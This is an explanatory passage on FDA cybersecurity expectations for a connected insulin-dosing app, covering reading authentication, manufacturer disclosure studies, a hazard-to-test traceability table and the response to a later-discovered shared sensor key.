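It also distinguishes data integrity from authenticity. A glucose reading can arrive exactly as the transmitter sent it and still come from an attacker's transmitter. A checksum alone would not reveal this, so the app must also verify the source.

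The company can pass some risk on to patients, for example by telling them not to pair a new sensor in a public place. The FDA accepts this only if the company has assessed the risk, explained it clearly and considered whether patients can do what they are asked. A warning on page 60 of the manual would not be enough. The company should watch patients pair a sensor in usability tests to see whether they follow the instruction.

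The FDA does not want companies to use security controls to keep people from their own data, so an app that rejects a vulnerable monitor could still display the monitor's readings without using them to order insulin.

### What manufacturers disclose

In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues reported that over 80% of manufacturers of devices with machine learning either gave no information about a security assessment or used an inadequate method. Another 5% used proprietary methods and 12% used existing techniques. The figure of over 65% from Mitra and colleagues dates from April 2025.

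These figures may understate the improvement among new devices, because the later count includes the old devices. If the two counts covered the FDA's full lists of 521 and 1,016 devices, and the older devices' results stayed the same, about half of the newer devices fell into the poor category. This is a rough estimate because neither paper gives exact counts.

Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 devices closely and found no security guideline for 11 of them, including the One Drop glucose system, which uses both Bluetooth and the Internet. Four manufacturers cited the FDA's 2014 security guidance. Another cited ISO 14971 and a software development standard, neither of which is mainly about security.

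The researchers set their own standard for adequacy, and they considered even the existing techniques insufficient for connected devices with machine learning. A manufacturer that did a careful FMEA and a threat model would therefore still have fallen short. The researchers also relied on public summaries, which leave out most of a submission, such as detailed threat models and penetration test reports.

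Also, of the 15 devices in Mitra and colleagues' table, 14 received authorisation before 2023, so the current law, section 524B, did not apply to their original applications. A count limited to applications since March 2023 would better test current practice, especially if the researchers could see the full files.

### One requirement from hazard to test

The FDA recommends *traceability*, which means that a reviewer can follow each risk from the threat model to the test results. For the requirement that the app verify its sensor readings, the records might look like this, with invented results:

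| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: The patient dies or is injured. |
| Hazard | H-1: The system gives insulin when glucose is low or about to become low. |
| Unsafe control action | App orders insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. |
| Attack scenario | Attacker on the Bluetooth link sends readings that climb from 65 to 190 mg/dL over two hours. |
| Risk before the safeguard | High exploitability; lowest simulated glucose 38 mg/dL |
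| Requirement | The app shall use a reading only if it can verify that the patient's own sensor sent it and that the reading is new. |
| Design | Sensor signs each reading together with a counter; app checks both. |
| Test evidence | App used none of 1,000 forged readings and none of 1,000 replayed ones. |
| Remaining risk | Attacker who obtains the sensor's secret key can sign false readings; the limit on correction insulin still applies. |

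If the check rejects all 1,000 forgeries in a test, the true acceptance rate for forgeries could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker sending one forgery per second would get one accepted about every five and a half minutes. The file therefore also needs an explanation of why nobody can guess a signature, and a test by people who look for ways around the check instead of repeating the same kind of forgery.

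The FDA recommends that penetration test reports describe the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. It also recommends testing for *vulnerability chaining*, in which an attacker exploits several flaws in sequence. Such testing could cover the phone and the sensor together. But the FDA defines a chain as a sequence in which later steps require earlier ones, and the phone leak does not fit that definition. The company should therefore ask the testers to try the attack both with and without the phone's data.

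### A newly published flaw in the sensor

Suppose a year after the app goes on sale, researchers report that every unit of one compatible monitor contains the same secret key. Anyone who extracts the key from one unit can sign false readings for all the others. The app still checks signatures correctly and would pass the original test again, but a valid signature from that monitor no longer proves where a reading came from.

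The company's SBOM would not reveal the problem because it lists the app's software, not the firmware in another company's sensor. The company also needs a list of compatible monitors and firmware versions, which someone has to check regularly against vulnerability databases and the sensor companies' notices.

The analyst can then work backwards through the trace. The flaw undermines the design entry, so the attack scenario is open again for patients who use this monitor. The analyst also has to change the multi-patient view, because one stolen key now works against all of these patients. The remaining safeguard is the limit on correction insulin, so the analyst has to repeat the simulation with signed false readings to find out how low glucose can fall.

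That result affects how quickly the company must act. The FDA calls a risk *controlled* if the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low, and *uncontrolled* otherwise. Under Section 524B, the company must release patches as soon as possible, outside its normal schedule, for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. It can patch other unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it has justified.

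The app company can't replace the sensor's key, but it can release an update that displays the monitor's readings without using them to dose insulin. Patients would need another way to get a dose in the meantime, or the update would leave their high glucose untreated. The company also has to check whether the change requires a new submission or a report to the FDA.

The update protects only patients who have installed it. If 10,000 people use the monitor and 70% have updated after a month, 3,000 are still exposed. The FDA recommends measuring how long a patch takes to produce and how long it takes to reach every device, and assessing the risk separately for each version still in use. Because the glucose model runs on a server, the company could also stop the server from calculating doses for old versions of the app.

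Changes to the model itself may get less attention. The FDA lists algorithm changes that don't alter the software's structure or connections as generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity. A company could reasonably read that as covering a retrained glucose model, but it should still repeat the false-reading simulation before releasing the model and record the new lowest glucose values in the file.
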